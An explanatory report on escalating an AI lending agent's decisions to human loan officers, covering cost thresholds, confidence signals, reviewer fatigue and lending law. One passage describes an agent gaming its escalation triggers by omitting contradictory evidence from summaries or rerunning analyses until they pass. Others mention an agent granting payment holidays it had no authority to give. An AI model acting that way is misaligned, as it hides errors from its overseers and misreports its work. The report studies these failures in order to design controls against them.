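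Averaging the sources would hide the disagreement between them. The bakery's figures of $600,000 and $360,000 average $480,000, so it would pass if the lender required revenue of $400,000. A florist with $480,000 on both its application and its bank statements would have the same average, even though its evidence is consistent and the bakery would fail if its deposits were the more accurate figure.

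Weighted scores have the same problem. Singh and Bhowmick weight a commercial vehicle policy 30% on the fleet, 45% on the drivers and 25% on operations. Suppose a firm scores 90 out of 100 for both its fleet and its operations but 40 for its drivers. Its total is 67.5, which would clear a pass mark of 60. In Singh and Bhowmick's example, the principal driver had three major violations in three years. The prototype's hard stop checked the number of violations directly and sent the case to a person regardless of the combined score.

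The lender can also apply its lending rule to each source separately and escalate if the results differ. The bakery qualifies on its declared revenue and fails on its deposits, so a person has to decide. If it qualified on both, the choice of source wouldn't affect the decision. But a large gap between the two figures might still mean that the owner had lied, so the lender also needs a limit on the gap.

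### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose again that an update makes the agent overlook applicants' existing debts. At the 12.6% excess loss rate calculated earlier, each $30,000 loan the agent wrongly approves costs the lender, on average, $3,780 more than a sound loan. An officer's review costs $60 and catches half the agent's errors.

Let e be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is e × $3,780. If an officer reviews the case, the lender pays $60 and still bears half of that expected cost, because the officer misses half of the errors. Escalating is cheaper when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review:

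e × 50% × $3,780 > $60

e > $60 ÷ $1,890 ≈ 3.2%

More generally, the lender should escalate when:

e > cost of review ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of an error)

This rule extends an older one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the "reject option" to Chow's work in 1970, which weighed the cost of a wrong classification against the cost of declining to classify. In the simplest version, software should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for AI agents. This threshold assumes that the person who takes over is always right, which would put the bakery lender's threshold at 1.6%. If officers catch only half of the errors, a review is worth half as much, so the threshold doubles.

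The other inputs matter at least as much:

| Change to the example | Escalate when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.2% |
| Officers catch every error | 1.6% |
| Officers catch a quarter of errors | 6.3% |
| A review costs $120 | 6.3% |
| The loan is for $10,000 | 9.5% |
| The loan is for $50,000 | 1.9% |
| The error lets through a fraudulent $30,000 loan, which costs $26,280 more than a sound one | 0.5% |

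The threshold for a $50,000 loan is a fifth of the threshold for a $10,000 loan. A lender that used one threshold for every loan would spend too much time on small loans and too little on large ones.

The rule leaves out the harm that reviewers can do. If officers wrongly refuse 5% of the sound loans they review, and each wrongful refusal costs the lender $900 in profit, the threshold rises to about 5.4%. This threshold still leaves out the refused borrower's loss, which is one reason to give officers better evidence as well as more cases.

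### Sending cases to the people who can help

The reject option depends only on how likely the software is to be wrong, while learning to defer also depends on how likely the person is to be right. Developers train a learning-to-defer system on past cases for which they know both the correct answer and what the experts decided, and it learns to hand over the cases in which the expert does better.

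Suppose the lender's officers are good at judging seasonal businesses but rarely spot forged bank statements. A system that chose cases based only on the agent's weaknesses would send both kinds to the officers. A system that had learned to defer would send them the seasonal businesses and leave suspected forgeries to another control, such as a request to the applicant's bank.

The bakery's lender would need many past cases with officers' decisions and outcomes, which take months or years to emerge. It can get part of the benefit sooner by estimating the share of errors that officers catch for each trigger. If officers catch 80% of the errors behind revenue conflicts but only 20% of those behind forgeries, the cost rule gives thresholds of 2.0% for revenue conflicts and 7.9% for forgeries.

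*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that hand cases to busy human experts, notes that the system gets the experts' feedback only on selected cases. If the bakery's lender reviewed only escalated cases, it would learn how often its triggers raise false alarms but not how many errors they miss. It therefore also has to send officers a random sample of the approvals that weren't escalated.

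### Setting thresholds from past cases

To apply the cost rule, the lender has to know the chance of error. A confidence score gives that chance only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the decisions with a score of 90% are correct. Few scores are calibrated well enough for this. Even after recalibration, the default probabilities from Tiwari's credit model differed from observed default rates by about six percentage points on average, nearly twice the lender's 3.2% threshold.

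Conformal methods avoid this problem by setting a threshold directly from past cases, without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. The lender could use one to decide how large a revenue gap should trigger escalation:

1. Staff choose 199 past applications in which an officer confirmed the declared revenue.
2. Software calculates the gap between declared revenue and deposits for each application and sorts the gaps from smallest to largest.
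3. The lender uses the 190th gap as its limit. Suppose this is 18%.

If the next honest applicant is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance of a gap above the limit is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. The bakery's application, with its 40% gap, would go to an officer. The 5% covers only false alarms among honest applicants, so it doesn't measure how many dishonest ones the trigger will catch.

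The guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This fails if a new broker brings in a different kind of business or if a recession changes everyone's deposits. Credit data can shift quickly. In Tiwari's Lending Club data, the default rate fell by about seven percentage points from one year's loans to the next. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all honest applicants. The trigger could flag 20% of businesses that take a lot of cash and hardly any others, so the lender should set a separate limit for cash businesses if it has enough past cases.

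A related approach limits the error rate among the cases the agent decides alone. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) counts the errors among past cases above a confidence threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose the lender's officers recheck 200 approvals with revenue gaps below 18% and find two errors. The observed error rate is 1%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.1%, just inside the lender's threshold. A third error would raise the upper limit to 3.8%.

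If staff had tried ten thresholds and chosen the one that looked best, the calculation would have to account for the extra attempts, and two errors would give an upper limit of 4.6%. Calibrating the scores doesn't remove the need for this step. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk at a chosen threshold as a separate statistical question.

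Shen's limit also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. It applies to the average across all approvals, so some groups could still have an error rate well above 3.2%. The lender should check the largest groups separately.

### What an agent's stated confidence is worth

The easiest signal to collect is the agent's stated confidence. Shen tested this on 11 small open models, using school science questions and questions designed around common misconceptions. The models' accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but their median stated confidence was always between 80% and 100%. At best, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 200 calibration questions per task, Shen could certify an error rate below 20% for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task, and below 10% for none, while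 the lender needs 3.2%. Larger models may well do better, but the lender should test them on its own applications before relying on their stated confidence.

Stated confidence was somewhat more useful in a lending task. Toles and colleagues had models select transactions and rate their confidence in each selection from 1 to 5, then discarded every selection rated below 5. Discarding these raised the score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 80.8% to 83.6%, and helped five of the other six models. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score fell from 80.7% to 77.8%.

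The lender could instead let the agent decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on several kinds of decision, including whether Lending Club had approved a loan application. They gave each model a hint about how accurate its prediction was likely to be and asked it to act or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same developer. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that the estimate for it exceeded 100%. A lender that replaced one model with another could therefore see its officers' workload rise or fall sharply, even if the new model was no better at judging loans.

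DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used the escalation rates to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated overall, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 in one group of online comments.

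Telling the models what mistakes cost helped them choose between acting and escalating, especially when they also had more room to reason. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, the two changes together raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 62.0% to 78.8%. In the bakery lender's example, a wrong decision costs 63 times as much as a review, so the agent would have to distinguish a 2% chance of error from a 4% chance.

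Further training made Qwen3.5-9B almost perfect at this choice when it had the hint. Without the hint, it invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score on the loan task fell from 100% to 84%. The model had learned to compare two numbers, which ordinary software can already do. This training doesn't help the lender find the true error rate, which is the difficult part.

The loan results are also limited because the task treated Lending Club's recorded decisions as the correct answers. The results measure how well the models predicted the lender's choices, not how well they predicted repayment.

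### When runs or models agree

Another popular check is to ask the same model several times, but this can miss errors that the model makes consistently. An agent that mistakes transfers between the bakery's own accounts for sales will probably do so in every run, and nine approvals out of ten could falsely reassure the lender. Toles and colleagues gave models two versions of the documents for each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The ratio for the other models ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues concluded that most errors came from consistent false beliefs.

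*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in rough numerical estimates. Repeated runs of one model scattered independently around that model's average error, so averaging more runs removes the scatter but not the average error.

Using different models helps less than it seems to, because they learn from similar text. In the same study, the average errors of different models were correlated at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another, where chance would have produced about 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, so buying better models may not make their agreement more informative.

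Voting can even make results worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify the right answer.

Suppose the lender uses two models that each misjudge 5% of applications. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of applications. If the second model repeated 60% of the first one's errors, both would be wrong on 3%, and a trigger based on disagreement would miss all of those cases.

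Disagreement is still a useful trigger, because at least one of the models must be wrong. Agreement shouldn't cancel a trigger that has already fired, even in designs that put a second model between the agent and the officer. *LoMASA* (2026), an assistant for business price quotes, sends uncertain cases to a slower model and then to a human. The bakery's lender could save officers some time this way, but a larger model that reads the same forged statement may reach the same wrong answer. A statement obtained directly from the bakery's bank would be a much better check.

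### The internal-confidence trigger

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text looks the same whether the model gave "approve" a probability of 95% or 55%. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, used these probabilities to measure what they call inner confidence. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price. It was right on 64.7% of the top fifth of items by inner confidence and about 51% of the bottom fifth.

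Stated confidence was less reliable. When Chen and colleagues repeated a question about the same item, the model reported slightly more confidence if it answered option A than if it answered option B. The model gave its confidence figure after writing its answer, so the answer influenced the figure. This supports having a lending agent write its risk grade before it receives the credit score.

Aldridge and Krawciw build on this work in a trigger for agents that detect fraud. It uses a signal, z, that software takes from inside the model before the model gives its answer. The case goes to a person if:

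z < μ − k × σ

Here μ is the average of z over a set of validated cases, σ is its standard deviation, and k is how many standard deviations below the average z must fall before the software escalates a case. If μ is 0.90, σ is 0.05 and k is 3, the software escalates any case with z below 0.75. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest basing z on how widely the model spreads its probabilities or how far the case lies from the validated ones. Both measures rise as a case becomes more doubtful, so the lender would have to reverse their sign for the formula to work.

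Aldridge and Krawciw favor an internal signal mainly because fraudsters can't see it. Criminals who can see a fraud score, or infer it from approvals and refusals, can alter their applications until the score improves. Aldridge and Krawciw would also recalibrate the trigger often, because fraudsters adapt within days or weeks.

The trigger has not been tested in the field. Aldridge and Krawciw's experiments use synthetic data and test other controls, and the evidence from Chen and colleagues concerns share prices. Chen and colleagues warn that models' probabilities are often miscalibrated, so they use only the ranking. The probabilities may also be unavailable, because suppliers of closed models often withhold them (*Inv-Entropy*, 2025).

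The signal can also miss mistakes that matter to a lender. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) distinguishes the probability of the text a model generates from the probability that its answer is correct. If the agent misreads the bakery's deposits early on, it may still give the word "approve" a probability close to 100%, because that word follows from the wrong figure.

The formula also sets its threshold by how unusual a case is, whereas the cost rule depends on how likely the decision is to be wrong. If z follows a bell curve, k = 3 flags about one validated case in 740, and k = 2 flags about one in 44. Neither rate is related to the lender's 3.2%. The lender could fix this by grouping past cases by their value of z, rechecking a sample from each group, and escalating cases in the groups whose error rates are too high. Until then, it should use the internal signal only to add cases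 to those the other triggers catch.

### Learning to avoid the triggers

Brokers can infer hidden triggers from delays, just as they can infer a ceiling, and advise their clients accordingly. The bakery's owner could then close the $240,000 gap in its revenue by moving $20,000 a month from one account to the other as if it were sales. Software can exclude transfers between accounts that the lender knows about, but the owner could use a friend's account. Tax records obtained directly from the tax authority are harder to fake, and the lender can vary the limit on the gap so that brokers can't aim just below it.

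An agent can come to avoid triggers without intending to deceive. If its developers reward completed cases and don't penalise missed conflicts, versions that notice fewer conflicts will look more productive. The agent might leave a contradictory statement out of its summary, or rerun an analysis until the result fits. As with the ceilings, the enforcement point should work from the original records and keep the result of every run.

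Automatic retries need the same care. When the compliance check in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype finds a conflict, the software reruns it once with a fuller prompt and escalates only if the second attempt doesn't pass. This may clear up a misreading without involving an officer, but the second run may also miss a real conflict. If the bakery's tax return and bank statements disagree, running the check again won't change the documents, so the case should go straight to an officer.

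Random reviews are harder to avoid because they don depend on what the application contains. If the lender sends officers a random 5% of the approvals that no trigger has flagged, the officers review at most 30 extra loans a week. If a broker gets 20 doctored applications past the triggers, there is a 64% chance that an officer reviews at least one. If officers catch half of the doctored applications they review, the chance that they catch at least one of the 20 is about 40%.

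## What happens when a case reaches a person

The rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost assumed that officers catch half of the agent's errors. The real share depends on what the lender shows them, how long they have to look at it and whether they can find out anything the agent couldn't.

### Handing over the case

The bakery's $30,000 application goes to an officer because its bank deposits are 40% below its declared revenue. The enforcement point holds the approval in the meantime, so the agent can't create the loan by trying again. The officer can approve the loan, refuse it, offer a smaller one or ask the bakery for more evidence.

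The officer first needs to know why the case has arrived. The screen should put the declared $600,000 beside the $360,000 that the deposits imply, and link each figure to the original document. A note such as "revenue partly verified" would hide the discrepancy. Tiwari's prototype keeps the model's prediction, its explanation, the relevant policy text and the supporting data separate, so a reviewer can trace each one. Tiwari checked the combined output on only one applicant, so the check can't show whether it helps reviewers make better decisions.

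*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports better evidence from a field experiment that varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that seeing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators overruled the algorithm, but helped them choose the right cases to overrule. They chose best when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other, though too much disagreement made decisions worse. The lender will therefore gain more by showing officers where the evidence conflicts than by telling them to be sceptical.

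It may also help to hold back the agent's recommendation at first, because an officer who reads "approve" before opening the file may look for reasons to agree. The bakery's officer could study the evidence, enter a provisional decision and only then see what the agent recommended and why. If the officer changes the decision, the record keeps both versions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the context did. The experiment varied the amount of information, not its order, so the lender should test this arrangement by holding back the recommendation in a random half of cases.

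The officer then records the decision and the reasons for it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender where an AI model recommends a decision, an amount, a rate and a term. An officer talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes, decides, and must write down the reasons and any new information. For the bakery, a useful entry might be "Card sales go to a second account, and statements from that bank show another $220,000 a year." An entry like "Satisfied with the explanation" would be useless to anyone checking the decision later.

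### While nobody answers

A case can wait for days when officers are busy or away, and the software needs a rule for that time.

If the lender automatically approves any case that no officer has opened within 48 hours, the trigger only delays a bad loan. A fraudster can wait, or submit more contradictory applications than the officers can open in that time. At the earlier figure of $26,280 per fraudulent loan, 20 of these approvals would cost about $526,000 more than 20 sound loans.

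Automatic refusal protects that money, but applicants lose out because the lender is short of staff. If nine in ten escalated applications are sound, 100 automatic refusals turn away 90 sound businesses and cost the lender $81,000 in profit, at $900 each. The lender would also struggle to give refused applicants a specific reason, because nobody has assessed their cases.

Leaving the case on hold is better, but the bakery may still lose the oven it wanted to buy. The hold therefore needs time limits that bring the case to someone's attention. The lender could tell the bakery the same day that a person is reviewing its application and when to expect an answer. If no officer opens the case within one working day, the software reassigns it, and after three days it goes to the head of credit. A senior officer must decide by day 20, ten days before the US notice deadline described below.

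What should stay in force during the wait depends on the action:

| Waiting for a decision | What applies meanwhile | Harm from a long wait |
|---|---|---|
| New loan | The lender makes no commitment | The bakery may lose its purchase |
| Payout to a new account | The lender keeps the money and charges no interest on it | The bakery's supplier goes unpaid |
| Cut in a credit limit | The old limit stays | The lender may lend more to a failing business |
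| Waiver of a late fee | The lender doesn't collect the fee | The lender waits for $40 |
| Request for a payment holiday | The original due date stands | The bakery may miss the payment before anyone answers |

The last row needs its own deadline. If the bakery asks on the 10th to skip a payment due on the 15th, an answer on the 20th comes too late, so the software should sort the queue by when each decision is needed as well as when each case arrived.

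The software should never loosen the triggers in response to a long queue, since that would give fraudsters another reason to flood the queue. If the head of credit loosens a threshold for a busy month, the change should expire on a fixed date, as a raised ceiling should.

### How many officers the lender needs

Suppose 20% of the lender's 1,000 weekly applications reach a person and each takes 45 minutes:

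200 cases × 45 minutes = 150 hours a week

After meetings, training and leave, an officer may have 30 productive hours a week, so the lender needs five officers. At 35%, the work takes 262.5 hours and needs nearly nine officers. At 45 minutes each, an officer can review 40 agent-prepared files a week, compared with the 20 new files assumed earlier. The $60 review cost in the previous section is based on 45 minutes at $80 an hour.

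The lower figure is optimistic for this lender. If half of its 400 weekly refusals depend on a judgement about credit risk, those 200 cases alone make up the full 20%. At the false-alarm rates used earlier, the triggers would add 115 sound applications, and random checks on unflagged approvals would add about 24. The total would be roughly 340 cases, or 34%. Under the $11.9 million ceiling, many more approvals would go to officers only because the agent had used up its allowance.

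The team needs more staff than the average week requires, because applications arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time can't clear what builds up on busy days. With 150 hours of work, a sixth officer would leave about 17% of the team's time free.

If the escalation rate rose from 20% to 35% and the lender kept five officers, the backlog would grow by 150 cases a week. After six weeks, 900 cases would be waiting, and a new case would wait about 31 days for an officer.

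### When review becomes a formality

Managers will probably ask the officers to work faster well before the queue gets that long. To finish 350 cases in 150 hours, the five officers can spend only about 26 minutes on each. Suppose this cuts the share of errors they catch from half to a quarter, and the agent is wrong in 10% of the escalated cases. At 45 minutes each, the officers would review 200 cases and catch ten errors. At 26 minutes each, they would review all 350, catch about nine errors and sign off on the other 26. They would catch more errors in total by working faster only if they still found at least 29% of the errors in the cases they reviewed.

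Chen, Cheng and colleagues found signs of fatigue at the Chinese lender. They estimated that officers added profit averaging 0.21% of the amount lent to the AI's recommendations. The officers added 0.23 percentage points less during the busiest hours of the day than at other times, so most of the average benefit of having officers disappeared during those hours. The effect is small compared with the variation from one loan to the next, and busy hours are only an indirect measure of fatigue.

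Officers can also stop checking even when they have plenty of time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and it can get worse as the machine improves. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a study of 181 professional recruiters, argues that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a person may do worse with a very accurate algorithm than with a less accurate one. If the lender's agent is right in 97 of every 100 cases, an officer can agree with it for weeks and rarely be wrong.

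Borrowers are unlikely to notice when this happens. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large German savings bank in which bankers had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The bankers changed some of the advice without lowering its average quality. Customers followed advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially on riskier investments. In a further experiment, this effect came mainly from emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was better. The bakery's owner may be just as reassured by an officer who hasn't read the file as by one who has, so customer satisfaction is weak evidence of careful review.

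The lender can limit the damage by capping each officer at eight cases a day and removing any button that approves cases in bulk. It should also avoid public comparisons of output. The Chinese lender displayed officers' progress on a large screen. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that officers who had fallen behind their peers added less profit.

### Can officers improve on the machine?

An older experiment suggests that people may do worst on the cases a lender would want to escalate. In 2013, a large US car lender introduced an automated underwriting system alongside its human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million applications that the lender had randomly assigned to the system or to a person, which led to 140,000 loans. The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Part of the extra profit came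 from interest rates that averaged 0.44 percentage points higher.

Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how hard it was to predict whether the borrower would default. The 2025 published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, human performance fell sharply, while the system's stayed fairly stable.

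The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. They were competing to win loans from car dealers, and the lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters accepted unusually risky borrowers just below that threshold. After three years, the system's loans just below the threshold had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans there. The experiment also compared people with a machine, whereas an officer at the bakery's lender starts from the agent's work and can call the applicant.

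*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sold goods on credit and used a model to set each customer's credit limit. A random half of the companies received an on-screen slider for adjusting the model's limits using their expertise and private information. Departures from the model grew by 18% more at the companies with the slider than at the others, and their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more.

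Credit risk improved only for customers that published no accounts and had no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for other customers. When several suppliers competed for a customer, the companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more sales. The experiment followed the companies for only three months after the slider's release. Suppliers may also know far more about regular customers than a lender knows about a first-time applicant.

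A later study by Chen, Cheng and colleagues looked more closely at when people help, using 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

The officers added more when they had learned something the model couldn't easily use. Their contribution was about 0.4 percentage points higher when their notes explained a lawsuit or an odd pattern in the applicant's cash flow. It was 1.0 point lower when the officer and the borrower came from the same town, which suggests favouritism. It was 1.5 points lower when the borrower also had loans from other lenders, a complicated situation that the AI already had extensive data on.

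These comparisons depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the officers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been as likely to default under the AI's terms as under the officers' terms, even though the officers lent larger amounts at lower rates for longer. They also had no data on refused applications, so the study can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

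Wang and colleagues' experiment partly fills that gap. According to Arizona State University, evaluators working with the algorithm rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who later defaulted. The gains came from correcting a fairly small number of the algorithm's mistakes. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) also found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

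This is a reason for the bakery's lender to send officers cases that a conversation or a new document could settle. The gap between declared revenue and deposits is a good example, because the owner can explain it and the officer can check the explanation. An officer who only recalculates the probability of default from the same 18 facts will probably make the estimate less accurate.

How the lender pays its officers also affects their decisions. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and to defaults when it evaluated them. After that, officers' knowledge of borrowers' businesses and families added more value and hometown ties did less damage, but fatigue and second-guessing the AI did more.

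### US deadlines and reasons

US law doesn't generally give the bakery a right to a human decision, but it limits how long the lender can take and requires the lender to explain a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Sending a complete file to an officer doesn't pause the 30-day period. If a required document is missing, the lender can instead send a notice, within 30 days, listing what it needs and setting a reasonable deadline.

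The notice rules depend on the applicant's size. The bakery's revenue is below $1 million, so the 30-day limit applies, though the lender may give the decision orally. If the lender tells the bakery it has a right to reasons but doesn't give them, the bakery has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to reply. For most larger businesses, the lender must give notice within a reasonable time and provide written reasons if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days. When a cut to an existing borrower's credit limit counts as an adverse action, the 30 days generally run from the cut.

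If the officer offers the bakery $20,000, less than it asked for, and the bakery doesn't accept, the lender must send a notice of adverse action within 90 days of making the offer, unless it included that notice with the offer.

The notice must give specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient, and a notice that cited only a "conflict trigger" would have the same problem. If the officer refused because the bakery's deposits didn't support its declared revenue, the lender has to state that in the notice. Under the regulation's official commentary, if a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application and a person then assesses and refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender therefore needs the officer's written record to comply with the law, and an explanation that the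 agent composes afterwards can't replace it.

Federal guidance on AI is less settled than the regulation. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The CFPB has since withdrawn many guidance documents, but Regulation B requires specific reasons with or without the circular. In an April bulletin, the OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and the model-risk guidance issued with the bulletin excludes AI agents.

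The OCC's November framework for its examiners covers agents but creates no new requirements for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, highlights the question of whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe warns that merely naming a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight. By that standard, a bank would struggle to defend a review by an officer who has 26 minutes, an incomplete file and a manager who discourages refusals.

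### Rights to human review in the EU and the UK

European law gives some borrowers a right to involve a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. A lender can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rule would protect a baker who trades under their own name, but not a limited company. It may still protect a company's owner if the lender assesses the owner's personal credit.

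Article 22 can still apply when an employee takes the final step in an automated lending process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. An agent's risk grade could also count as an automated decision if the loan officer almost always follows it.

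The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans to consumers and applies from 20 November 2026. Its right to human intervention covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, respond to it and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive doesn't cover the bakery's business loan, but it would generally cover a personal loan to the bakery's owner to replace a family car.

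The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Lenders must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports a delay for high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive still apply in the meantime.

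The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, lenders have more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. Lenders must still tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen may not count.

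These rights add to the officers' work. If a European lender refused 400 individuals a week and one in ten asked for a review, the 40 extra cases would take 30 hours a week at 45 minutes each and require another officer. That officer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and has the power to reverse it.

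## Keeping the agent from altering contract terms

A credit officer who reviews the bakery's file can give it more time to pay, but the lender's agent can't, because the action register forbids it to change contract terms. An agent that services loans still routinely reports what the bakery owes, offers new borrowers a choice of repayment periods and answers questions about late fees. All of these involve terms, so the lender has to decide exactly which actions the ban covers.

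### Applying, choosing, changing and promising

| Act | Example at the bakery's lender | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a term | A credit line costs a published index plus six percentage points, and the index falls | Permitted, with fixed software calculating the rate |
| Choosing among approved terms | A new borrower can repay over 12, 24 or 36 months at prices the lender has set | Permitted, from the approved list |
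| Changing an agreed term | The bakery signed for 36 months and now wants 38 | Forbidden |
| Saying something a borrower may rely on | The agent writes "we won't charge a late fee this month" | Permitted only for facts in the loan record |

Until the bakery signs, the agent can replace a 24-month offer with a 36-month one from the list. After that, the same switch changes the contract, so it needs the bakery's consent and a decision by someone with authority to bind the lender.

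Adjusting a variable rate is the clearest example of applying a contract term rather than changing it, because the formula determines the new rate. When the index falls from 5% to 4.75%, the credit line's rate falls from 11% to 10.75%. Some agreements instead let the lender raise its margin when it sees fit. The lender should treat such an increase as a change in terms, even though the contract allows it, because someone has to decide that the borrower should pay more.

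Statements are the hardest to control, because a promise can mislead the bakery without changing anything in the loan ledger.

### Why the ban covers small amounts

Suppose the bakery borrowed its $30,000 over 36 months at a fixed 12% a year. It pays $996.43 a month and owes about $21,168 after a year. Letting it postpone two payments without interest would cost the lender about $423, which looks trivial for an agent that can approve $50,000.

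The ceilings wouldn't count this cost because a payment holiday commits no new money. If the agent gave the same concession to 2,000 similar borrowers, the lender would lose about $850,000 in interest and wait longer for about $4 million in payments, without using any of its $11.9 million rolling ceiling.

Restoring the old schedules would require each borrower's agreement. A change can also damage the lender's rights against people other than the borrower. If the owner's brother guaranteed the loan, a substantial change made without his consent may release him from the guarantee, unless the guarantee allows such changes.

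Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that can answer account questions but can't waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. This example is part of the law firm's advice on drafting supplier contracts, not an OCC rule. The OCC's framework does allow examiners to treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. A sensible payment holiday could therefore count as a control failure if the agent had no authority to grant it.

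### How software can bind the lender

US law has long allowed software to make contracts. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, lets an "electronic agent" form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if nobody at the lender reviewed the terms. The official comments treat the software as a tool and make its user generally responsible for the results. The comments also anticipate software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to adapt the definition.

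The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 states have adopted the model law, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* repeats the model law's rules on electronic agents almost word for word. New York is still covered by federal law. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (the E-SIGN Act), a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

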